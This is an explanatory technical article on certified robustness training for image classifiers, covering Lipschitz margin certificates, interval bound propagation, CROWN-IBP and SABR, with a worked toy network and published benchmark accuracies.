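# Certified training of image classifiers with interval and Lipschitz bounds, and its extension to text

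## What a robustness certificate is and how a Lipschitz constant gives one

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "bus". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each multiply their input by a matrix of learned weights, add a constant and apply a simple nonlinear function. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the network returns the class with the highest score. These networks classify ordinary photographs well, but a small, carefully chosen change to an image can alter their answer. Certified training produces classifiers for which one can prove, image by image, that no change below a stated size alters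 the answer.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the altered images adversarial examples. They used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change that would move an image into a wrong class. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that worked and that a person can hardly see. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 1 left 51% of the digits correctly classified, even though it made them almost unreadable. Even strong random noise is therefore a poor test of how a classifier handles the worst small change.

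### Margins, perturbation sets and accuracies

The margin of a classifier at an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive exactly when the classifier is right. A guarantee that small changes to the input cannot make the margin negative must specify which changes count as small. The perturbation set contains every changed version of the input for which the guarantee must hold. For images, it is usually the set of all images within a distance ε of the original, commonly measured by ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ set of radius 0.1 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.1 at once.

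The same radius allows very different changes in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. A 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784 pixel values, and changing each of them by ε gives a change of ℓ2 length 28ε. A guarantee for ℓ2 radius 1 therefore covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to a radius of 1/28, or about 0.036.

A certificate is a computed proof that the predicted class is the same everywhere in a perturbation set, and the certified radius is the distance up to which the proof holds. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes being robust from having a certificate. A network may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. Exact proofs are always possible for a linear classifier, but they may show that the safe distance is tiny.

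Papers in this field report several accuracies. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that the classifier gets right. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still gets right after a particular attack, and certified accuracy is the share it gets right with a certificate at the stated radius. Ideally, papers would also report true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the classifier is right on the entire perturbation set. This usually can't be computed for large networks, but it lies between certified and adversarial accuracy.

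### An example network

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The correct class has the score h₂ and the only other class has the score 2h₁, so the margin is h₂ − 2h₁. At the input (1, 0.5), h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 1.5, so the margin is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

Now let each input move by up to 0.1 in either direction, which is an ℓ∞ perturbation set of radius 0.1. The difference x₁ − x₂ never falls below 0.3 and the sum x₁ + x₂ never falls below 1.3. Both ReLUs therefore receive positive numbers throughout the set and pass them on unchanged, and the margin simplifies to

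(x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = 3x₂ − x₁.

The margin is smallest when x₂ is as low and x₁ as high as the set allows, at (1.1, 0.4), where it equals 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1. This true minimum is positive, so the classifier is robust at this input and radius.

### What an attack can show

An attack searches the perturbation set for the input on which the classifier does worst. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss, which training minimises and which grows as the margin shrinks, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent repeats smaller steps of this kind and moves the image back into the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. On the example network, a single gradient step reaches the true worst case, (1.1, 0.4), because the margin is linear throughout the set. An attack that changed only x₁ would stop at a margin of 0.4,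 which overstates the classifier's robustness. The margin that any attack reaches is an upper bound on the true minimum.

In real networks the margin is not linear over the set, so a gradient search can stop at a point that is only the worst in its neighbourhood. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, without outliers. They took this as evidence that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. That inference is reasonable, but they conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. Their network for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under the attack. Its true robust accuracy could be lower by an amount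 that the experiment cannot determine.

Defences that rested on such tests have a poor record. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, none of which came with a certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which kept attackers from using the gradient to find adversarial examples but did not remove those examples. They then built attacks that got around this obstacle, showing that a defence that survives known attacks may still fail against new ones.

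### Why exact verification is hard

Checking the whole perturbation set exactly avoids the unreliability of searching, and was possible for the example network, but it can become infeasible as the number of ReLUs grows. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, returning zero. Once all these states are fixed, the network is a linear function that standard methods can minimise, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The example network has four combinations, of which only one occurs in the perturbation set. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks with 300 ReLUs for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which was possible only because its algorithm did not have to consider the two states separately for many of the ReLUs.

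They also argued that no method is likely to escape this in general, because the problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that one can check a proposed solution quickly, that nobody knows an algorithm which always finds a solution in reasonable time, and that such an algorithm would also solve a huge range of other problems thought to be intractable. The argument builds logic puzzles into networks. In the problem known as 3-SAT one has a list of clauses, each made of three true-or-false variables (or their negations) joined by "or", and asks whether some assignment satisfies all of them. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The negation of x is then 1 − x, and a clause with parts a, b and c becomes

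1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which equals 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. Adding up the outputs of n clauses gives n only if every clause holds. Whoever can decide whether any input drives the network's output to n can therefore solve the puzzle.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof. Network inputs are real numbers, and the part of the construction meant to keep them close to 0 or 1 also allowed values in between. Katz and colleagues had also not shown that a solution can always be written compactly enough to check quickly. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of active ReLUs as the solution, which leaves only a linear problem to solve. The original conclusion still holds, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

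Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, while deciding whether every input in the set is safe is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) explains. A single counterexample quickly refutes a claim of safety, but no equally short proof is known for when the claim is true. Some networks may still be easy to verify, but any verifier that always settles the question is expected to take exponential time in the worst case. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the usual alternative of solving an easier, relaxed problem in polynomial time and accepting that some robust inputs will go unproved.

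### The worst-case loss and its two kinds of estimate

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ so as to minimise the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the robust version of this aim as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max loss(θ, x + δ, y),

where the maximum runs over all changes δ that the perturbation set allows. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss. If it is low enough on an image, no allowed change can alter the answer there. Computing it exactly runs into the hardness just described, so training has to work with an estimate, and it matters a great deal on which side of the true value the estimate lies.

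Adversarial training replaces the maximum loss over allowed input changes with the loss an attack finds. The attack may miss the worst change, so the loss it finds is at most the true worst-case loss, and reducing it doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss is small. Certified training instead minimizes a sound upper bound, which may be far above the worst-case loss but is never below it, so a small bound guarantees a small worst-case loss.

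Such an upper bound follows from lower bounds on score differences. The standard classification loss, cross-entropy, equals log(1 + Σ exp(−d)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes and d is the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score. The loss rises as any d falls. In the example network, it is 0.47 at the original input and 0.64 at the true worst case. The crude attack that changes only x₁ reaches a loss of 0.51. A sound method that could show only that the margin stays above zero would give an upper bound of log 2, or about 0.69.

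Even in this example, the sound bound overestimates the risk, so the loss of 0.69 penalizes the network for a risk it does not face. When bounds are loose, this excess penalty can dominate training, so much of the work on certified training concerns the choice of bound. One option is interval bounds, which carry a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the layers. The other is Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast the scores can change as the input changes.

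### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest number L such that

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ for every x and δ.

The Lipschitz constant is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. The two changes can be measured with different distances, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines the constant for any pair. Below, both distances are ℓ2.

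Szegedy and colleagues had already computed an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of each layer of an image network. They noted that sufficiently small limits rule out adversarial examples, though large ones do not show that such examples exist. They did not give a radius for an individual image. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave the first formal guarantees of this kind, and *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) put the result into a form that needs only the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

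The derivation is short. Let F(x) be the vector of class scores, with Lipschitz constant L, and let m be the margin of the predicted class over its closest rival. Suppose a change δ lowers the score of the predicted class by a and raises the score of some rival by b. Their difference then shrinks by a + b. The two movements are components of the change in the score vector, whose length is at most L‖δ‖, so

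a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖².

For any two numbers (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), and hence

a + b ≤ √2·L‖δ‖.

The rival cannot overtake as long as a + b stays below the original difference between the two scores. That difference is at least m for every rival, so the prediction cannot change while ‖δ‖ is less than

m / (√2·L).

This is the margin certificate. Once L is known, computing it takes one ordinary evaluation of the network, because it depends only on L and the scores. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images whose correct class leads by more than √2·L·ε. The factor √2 changes for other distances, and Brau and colleagues give the general form. For ℓ∞ the factor is 2, since both scores can then move by the full L‖δ‖ at once.

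The √2 covers the case where the winning score falls and the rival's rises at equal speed, each as fast as their joint limit permits. In many networks the scores cannot move this way, so the radius can be larger if the Lipschitz constant K of the margin itself is known. The radius is then m/K, which is never smaller than m/(√2·L). With more than two classes, the radius is the smallest ratio of the winning score's lead over a rival to the Lipschitz constant of that score difference.

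In the example network, bounding the margin directly certifies a larger radius than bounding the pair of scores. Where both ReLUs are active, the margin is 3x₂ − x₁, whose gradient has length √10, or about 3.16. The other combinations of active and inactive units give smaller gradients, so K = 3.16 everywhere and the certified radius is 0.5/3.16 = 0.158. This radius is exact because the margin reaches zero at (1.05, 0.35), which is 0.158 from the input. The pair of scores (h₂, 2h₁) has the constant L = 2.83, and the general formula gives a radius of only 0.5/4 = 0.125. The corners of the ℓ∞ set of radius 0.1 are at ℓ2 distance 0.141 from the input, so the radius 0.158 proves the whole set safe, but the radius 0.125 does not. The classifier is equally robust in both cases, so a failed certificate is not evidence of an adversarial example.

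Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem is finer still, since it uses only the steepest gradient of each score difference within a ball around the image. In their experiments, these local constants were up to eight times smaller than global ones. They also objected to global constants on principle. They thought an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat within each class and drops sharply at the border, and a global constant reflects only the drop. Brau and colleagues describe a case that weakens this objection. Let the score of a two-class classifier be the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score never changes faster than the input, so its global constant is 1, and its absolute value at each image is the largest radius that any certificate could give. Robustness therefore doesn't require sharp drops, though networks trained in the usual way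 tend to have them. Local constants also take a lot of computation, and Hein and Andriushchenko worked out their bound only for networks with a single hidden layer and for kernel methods, an older type of classifier.

A certificate shows that a classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a network classifies a bus as a cat by a wide margin, the formula certifies "cat" over a wide radius, and a classifier that returned "cat" for every image would have an unlimited radius on every image. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the certified images that the classifier also gets right. Checking this requires the correct label, which is available for a test set but not for a new image in use.

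The certificate is sound but nearly useless for a conventionally trained network. Tsuzuku and colleagues computed it for one such network on 28-by-28-pixel images and got a median ℓ2 radius of 0.012, which covers a change of one brightness level out of 255 in a handful of pixels.

One response is to leave the network unchanged and certify a different classifier built on top of it. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight ℓ2 guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A clearer majority gives a larger certified radius, but because the method estimates that majority from a sample, the certificate holds only with a chosen probability. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, put the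 number of evaluations needed at 10,000 to 100,000 per image. Certified training keeps the deterministic proof, which takes little computation to check, and instead changes the network so that its margins are large compared with the bound on how fast they can shrink.

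## Training on interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in a network's calculation with an interval that is certain to contain it. It starts with one interval for each pixel value, which together describe the perturbation set, and uses simple arithmetic to carry them through the layers to the class scores. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, nothing in the perturbation set can change the answer. The method suits ℓ∞ perturbation sets because they already give each pixel value x its own interval, from x − ε to x + ε.

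In 2018, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev were the first to train a network on interval bounds, which they tried alongside more complex shapes. Later that year, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues found a loss and a training schedule with which plain intervals outperformed most of the more precise methods of the time (*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*). Later work mostly builds on their procedure.

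### How intervals pass through a network

For a linear layer it is convenient to describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. If the layer has the weight matrix W and the constants b, the output intervals have

centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radii add up regardless of sign, because each input may move in whichever direction shifts the output most. Convolutions, the linear layers found in most image networks, follow the same rule.

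A ReLU is easier to handle using the two ends of the interval, because its output never decreases as its input grows. An input between l and u therefore gives an output between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

A full pass takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network. Gowal and colleagues timed one epoch (a single run through the training images) for a small network on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds, IBP 3.5 seconds, and adversarial training with seven attack steps 8.5 seconds. A certified method by Wong and colleagues, which used tighter bounds, took two minutes.

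The example network from the previous section shows what this speed costs in precision. Its hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), its margin is h₂ − 2h₁, and its input is (1, 0.5). At ε = 0.1 both inputs have radius 0.1. The difference and the sum therefore have centres 0.5 and 1.5 and radius 0.2 each, which gives the intervals [0.3, 0.7] and [1.3, 1.7]. Both lie above zero, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The lowest margin these intervals allow pairs the lowest h₂ with the highest h₁:

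1.3 − 2 · 0.7 = −0.1.

The true minimum is 0.1, so IBP fails to certify an input at which the classifier is in fact robust.

Each hidden interval is exact on its own, but the next step introduces error by treating the two units as independent when both depend on the same inputs. h₁ reaches 0.7 only at the input (1.1, 0.4) and h₂ falls to 1.3 only at (0.9, 0.4), so no single input produces both values. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that, in general, the bounds correspond to no actual perturbation. For small ε, the true minimum of the example margin is 0.5 − 4ε, while the interval bound is 0.5 − 6ε. IBP therefore certifies only radii below 0.083, although the classifier is robust up to 0.125.

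Interval bounds get looser as networks get deeper. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki et al., 2019) illustrates this with a square that each layer rotates by 45 degrees. The smallest upright square around the result has sides √2 times as long, and the next layer starts from this larger square. After eight rotations, the true set is back in its original position, but the box around it is 16 times as wide.

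### From score intervals to a training loss

The training loss is the cross-entropy computed from worst-case scores, which are the lower end of the score interval for the correct class and the upper end for every other class. This loss is never below the true worst-case loss. In the example network it is 0.74, and the true worst-case loss is 0.64. Ordinary gradient-based training can minimise it directly because the bounds are computed with the same kinds of operation as the network itself.

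Gowal and colleagues tighten the bound a little at the last layer. If a hidden unit feeds two scores, computing a separate interval for each score would treat that unit as high in one and low in the other. They merge the last linear layer with the subtraction of one score from another, so that contributions common to both scores cancel before any interval arithmetic. In the example this gains nothing, because no hidden unit feeds both scores. On a small MNIST network at ε = 0.4, merging raised certified accuracy by 3.9 percentage points with a simpler loss than cross-entropy. Larger networks gained less.

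The complete training loss is a weighted sum,

κ · (loss on the unchanged image) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores),

with a weight κ between 0 and 1.

### Introducing the perturbation gradually

Training fails if it uses the full ε from the first step. In the same MNIST setting at ε = 0.4, no network that started this way exceeded 11.35% accuracy, the accuracy of answering "1" for every digit. An untrained network's score intervals are so wide that the worst-case loss gives little guidance for classification.

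The remedy is to train in three phases. During the warm-up, the network trains on unchanged images only. During the ramp-up, ε grows steadily from 0 to its final value while κ falls from 1 to a final value of 0.5 or 0. Both then stay fixed for the remaining steps. For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues used 5,000 of the 100,000 training steps for warm-up and 50,000 for ramp-up. They also trained with an ε 10% larger than the radius they meant to certify, since this made the guarantees generalize better to new images.

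IBP training is sensitive to how fast ε increases. When Morawiecki and colleagues raised ε 2.5 times faster on MNIST, training no longer converged. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, a large network trained at the original pace had no certified test images for more than 100 epochs, although its clean accuracy had reached about 80%. The intervals in the hidden layers stayed stable in successful runs but never stabilized in the failed MNIST run. Morawiecki and colleagues therefore added the squared widths of all intervals to the loss. With the schedule unchanged, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 by over 20 percentage points after 100 epochs, but final results were comparable to those of ordinary IBP.

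### What the first results showed

The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Gowal and colleagues reported in 2018. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. The ImageNet photographs fall into 1,000 classes and were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Images | ε | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, IBP | Certified accuracy, IBP | Best certified accuracy published before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
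| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 96.3 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.4 | 98.3 | 92.0 | 80.7 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 94.9 | 85.2 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.3 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 53.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.3 | 49.5 | 32.0 | 26.7 (at 7.65/255) |
| ImageNet, reduced | 1/255 | 51.2 | 16.0 | 6.1 | not given |

IBP's advantage was greatest at large radii. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the slower method of Wong and colleagues still did better, and on SVHN, IBP and its best predecessor performed about equally well. The ImageNet figure is low, but it is above the 0.1% that a classifier would score by always giving the same answer.

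The 32.0% entry for CIFAR-10 needs a correction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that Gowal's group later told them this result depended on an additional adversarial training loss. Without that loss, the figure was 27.1%, hardly better than the earlier record.

Except on ImageNet, these certified accuracies come from an exact solver with a time limit of ten minutes per image, so they could be high even if the interval bounds were very loose. Interval bounds are loose for most networks, but they are nearly exact for these networks, which were trained on them. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the interval bounds alone certified 31.56% of the images, and the solver raised this only to 32.04%. Adversarial accuracy was 34.8%, so the true robust accuracy is known to within three points. At 2/255 the solver made a larger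 difference, raising the total from 44.1% to 50.0%.

This lowered clean accuracy from 83% to under 50% at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues noticed that few weights in their networks' first-layer filters were far from zero, and concluded that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can represent. Larger networks would compensate, but their intervals grow faster at the start of training, so they suggested using tighter bounds during that period.

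### CROWN-IBP: tighter bounds at the start

Zhang and colleagues developed CROWN-IBP to correct instability early in training, when the interval bounds are loosest. The method combines interval bound propagation (IBP) with linear relaxation, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines.

CROWN-IBP first runs ordinary IBP to get a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input to each ReLU. If l is negative and u is positive, it bounds the ReLU between two lines. The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. If the interval doesn't contain zero, the ReLU is already linear and needs no lines. CROWN-IBP then works backwards from a score difference, replacing each ReLU with whichever line keeps the result a lower bound and multiplying the layers together. This gives a single linear function of the pixels, whose minimum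 over the perturbation set is easy to compute.

Because the calculation ends at the pixels, it accounts for the inputs that hidden units share. In the example network, both ReLUs are active throughout the set, so the backward pass recovers the margin 3x₂ − x₁ and its exact minimum of 0.1. Since this minimum is positive, it certifies the input that IBP could not.

CROWN-IBP takes its backward pass from an older verifier, CROWN. CROWN repeats that pass for the units of every hidden layer, which is far too slow for training large networks. CROWN-IBP runs it only for the score differences, which takes about as much computation as one ordinary evaluation per class.

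For training, Zhang and colleagues averaged the two lower bounds on each score difference, with weight β on the CROWN-IBP bound and 1 − β on the interval bound. Any such average is still a sound lower bound. They usually lowered β from 1 to 0 during the ramp-up, so training started with the tighter CROWN-IBP bound and ended with only the interval bound.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with identical architectures and no clean loss (κ = 0), CROWN-IBP reached 33.1% certified accuracy and 46.0% clean accuracy, compared with 28.8% and 40.6% for IBP. Ending at κ = 0.5 instead raised the clean accuracy of CROWN-IBP to 54.5% but lowered its certified accuracy to 30.5%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best certified accuracy was 93.0%. Zhang and colleagues also trained 35 other small and medium-sized architectures with ramp-ups of different lengths. When the ramp-up was short and κ was 0, IBP failed to converge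 reliably on some of them, while CROWN-IBP did consistently better.

### Exploding intervals and dead units

CROWN-IBP still needed long training schedules, and one later version trained for 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) traced the need for long schedules to two faults in IBP training.

The first is the size of the random weights with which training begins. In an ordinary evaluation, positive and negative weights largely cancel, and standard initialisation sets their size so that signals keep a steady strength from layer to layer. Interval radii add up the absolute values of the weights, so nothing cancels. If a layer has n inputs per unit, and its weights have mean zero and a typical absolute value of w, the expected width of the intervals changes by a factor of

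n · w / 2

per layer. The division by 2 comes from the ReLU, which on average removes half of the width. For the common Xavier initialisation this factor is √n / 4, which reached 45 in one layer of their networks with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π) / n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

The second fault is that training switches off too many ReLUs. If a ReLU's input stays below zero throughout the perturbation set, its output is always 0 and its output interval has no width. Minimising the worst-case loss favours such units for that reason alone, even though they contribute nothing to the classification and pass no gradient back. Short training schedules make the problem worse.

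To counter it, Shi and colleagues put batch normalisation after every linear layer, where earlier certified networks had used it in some layers or none. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and variance over a batch of images. In IBP training, this also moves the intervals back towards zero, so fewer of them lie entirely on the negative side. The rescaling partly interferes with the new initialisation, but their experiments indicate that it doesn't cancel the benefit. During the ramp-up, they also penalised intervals that widen from layer to layer and an imbalance between active and inactive units.

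Together these changes gave a certified accuracy of 35.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 160 epochs, whereas Gowal and colleagues had trained for 3,200. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the same changes gave 17.6% at 1/255 after 80 epochs. Total training computation fell by a factor of 20 to 60 compared with the best previous methods.

Shorter schedules had some drawbacks. Later work often dropped the gradual change of κ as unnecessary. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) used an automatic search to choose all the settings for IBP and CROWN-IBP. The search repeatedly selected a larger share of clean loss and longer warm-up and ramp-up phases than had become usual. With CROWN-IBP, the selected settings raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 almost six points above the best published results. The three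 researchers tuned on the test images, as Shi and colleagues and others had done, and showed that this practice inflates the scores.

### Why looser bounds can train better

At large radii, a tighter bound gives a worse training signal, although one would expect the reverse. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the linear relaxation of Wong and colleagues and got 20.8% certified and 29.0% clean accuracy, both far below IBP. At 2/255 the two methods certified equally many images. The best setting of β in CROWN-IBP follows the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues kept the tighter bound to the end of training at 2/255 but phased it out at 8/255, and Kaulen and colleagues found similar settings by automatic search.

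Which bound is tighter also depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Interval bounds left 10.7% of the test images uncertified and CROWN left 65.3%, although CROWN is normally much tighter. One reason is that CROWN's linear lower bound on a ReLU can fall below zero, whereas the interval lower bound is never negative.

Zhang and colleagues conjectured that linear relaxations restrict the weights too much. In a small MNIST network they trained with Wong and colleagues' method, the second layer's weights did not grow during training. They began to shrink slightly once ε reached about 0.2, and the certified error rose at about the same time. Under CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing. This is a correlation in one small network, and it does not explain why the tighter bound has this effect.

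In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues argued that tighter relaxations can give worse training results because they produce losses that are harder to minimise. They singled out two properties besides tightness, continuity (a small change in the weights never makes the bound jump) and sensitivity (how sharply the bound reacts to such changes).

CROWN's rule for the lower line can make the bound discontinuous in the weights. The rule picks slope 1 if u is larger than the absolute value of l, and slope 0 otherwise. Take a unit with l = −1. At u = 0.99, the lower line is flat and gives a lower bound of 0 on the unit's output. At u = 1.01, the line has slope 1 and the bound falls to −1. A tiny change in one weight can thus move the bound by 1, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. The ends of an interval, ReLU(l) and ReLU(u), change smoothly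 or stay constant. The slope of CROWN's upper line, u / (u − l), also depends on every weight in the earlier layers, which makes the bound a more complicated function of the weights than the interval bound is.

This explains the trouble with tighter bounds, but not why IBP training works when its own bounds are so loose. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines how training removes the looseness. It defines tightness as the width of the smallest interval that contains all true outputs, divided by the width of the IBP interval. In the example network, the true margin runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and the IBP interval from −0.1 to 1.1, so the tightness is 0.8/1.2, or two thirds.

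For a network of two linear layers, the true radii depend on |W₂W₁|, in which contributions of opposite sign cancel. The IBP radii depend on |W₂||W₁|, which prevents this cancellation because the absolute values are taken first. Tightness is 1 exactly when, for every input and output, all the paths between them through the hidden units have the same sign. In the example, x₂ satisfies this condition, since raising it raises the margin through both hidden units. Raising x₁ raises the margin by 1 through h₂ and lowers it by 2 through h₁, so the margin falls by 1, but IBP adds the sizes of the two effects and gives 3.

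If a network with d inputs and d outputs meets the condition and has no zero weights, the signs in one row and one column of W₂W₁ determine all the others. With d = 10, only 19 of the 100 signs are free. Such a network can represent far fewer functions than an unconstrained one, which may explain the loss of clean accuracy.

Untrained networks are far from this condition. With two linear layers and 500 hidden units, the expected tightness is about 0.06, and it shrinks exponentially with depth. The initialisation of Shi and colleagues does not raise tightness, because rescaling the weights changes the true and computed widths in proportion. Training on the interval loss does raise it. Mao and colleagues proved this for linear networks under additional assumptions, then measured tightness in ReLU networks. On CIFAR-10 they compared IBP with adversarial training and with COLT, which trains on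 tighter relaxations and uses no interval bounds. The COLT accuracies are those published earlier for the same architecture.

| Training method | ε | Tightness | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | not given |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | not given |
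| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

At radius 2/255, COLT has higher clean and certified accuracy than IBP with almost no tightness, so the restriction that IBP imposes is unnecessary at that radius. At 8/255, IBP certifies more images than COLT, but its clean accuracy is almost ten points lower. The paradox therefore depends on the radius. When the perturbation set is large, training a network that is easy to bound helps certification more than computing precise bounds on a network that is hard to bound.

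Mao and colleagues found that the share of training images IBP could certify peaked at seven layers, whereas widening the layers kept raising it, with diminishing returns. This fits their theory, in which initial tightness falls exponentially with depth but only as the inverse square root of width. Width helped little on test images. Doubling it raised IBP's certified accuracy from 55.9% to 56.2% at 2/255 and brought no improvement at 8/255.

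Wang and colleagues proved that IBP training of a two-class network with one hidden layer will, with high probability, end with an interval certificate for every training example if the layer is wide enough and ε is small enough. The largest ε the proof allows shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube of the number of training examples, which puts it far below the radii in the tables above. The proof gives no guarantee for a larger ε, however wide the layer is.

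In further experiments, Mao and colleagues found that the tightness of a trained network depended mainly on the size of the box propagated through it during training, and much less on the radius to be certified. Smaller boxes restricted the network less and, up to a point, improved both clean and certified accuracy. This helps explain why SABR and MTL-IBP, two later methods that combine interval bounds with adversarial attacks, work well.

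## Combining interval bounds with adversarial attacks

Interval training restricts a network more than robustness requires, because its loss also penalises loose bounds. Since 2022, several methods have eased this restriction by bounding only part of the perturbation set or by giving the interval loss a small weight, with an adversarial attack providing the rest of the training signal. Their losses can fall below the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. Every certificate has to come from running a verifier on the trained network.

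### Why full-size boxes restrict too much

In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) explain the excess restriction by splitting each bound into a centre and a radius. Training can lower the interval loss by raising the centre, which improves classification, or by shrinking the radius, which makes the scores respond less to the input. In the example network at ε = 0.1, the margin interval has centre 0.5 and radius 0.6. A third of that radius is an artefact of the bounds, yet the loss penalises all of it. The penalty lowers clean accuracy when the features that separate the classes are also sensitive to small changes.

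Boxes widen quickly as they pass through a network. In their measurements, most linear and convolutional layers multiplied the boxes' width by 10 to 100. ReLU layers narrow the boxes, but by a smaller fraction when the boxes are wide. A very narrow box usually lies on one side of zero, so it keeps its width at active units and loses it at inactive ones. After interval training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, about 26% of the units were active, so very narrow boxes would keep about 26% of their width on average. A very wide box contains zero at almost every unit and keeps about half its width. Halving the width of the input box therefore more than halves the width of the output box.

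### SABR: a small box around an attack

Müller and colleagues combined interval bounds with adversarial attacks in SABR (small adversarial bounding regions). For each training image, SABR first uses projected gradient descent to search the whole perturbation set for a point with a high loss. It then centres a box on that point with radius τ·ε, where τ is a chosen ratio between 0 and 1. If the box would extend beyond the perturbation set, SABR moves its centre towards the original image until the box fits. Ordinary interval propagation of this small box through the network gives the training loss. The method is equivalent to IBP at τ = 1 and to adversarial training at τ = 0.

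In the example network, the attack reaches the true worst case, (1.1, 0.4). With τ = 0.5 the box has radius 0.05, so its centre moves back to (1.05, 0.45). The difference x₁ − x₂ then lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and the sum x₁ + x₂ between 1.4 and 1.6, which gives a lowest margin of

1.4 − 2 · 0.7 = 0.

This is halfway between the interval bound for the full set, −0.1, and the true minimum, 0.1.

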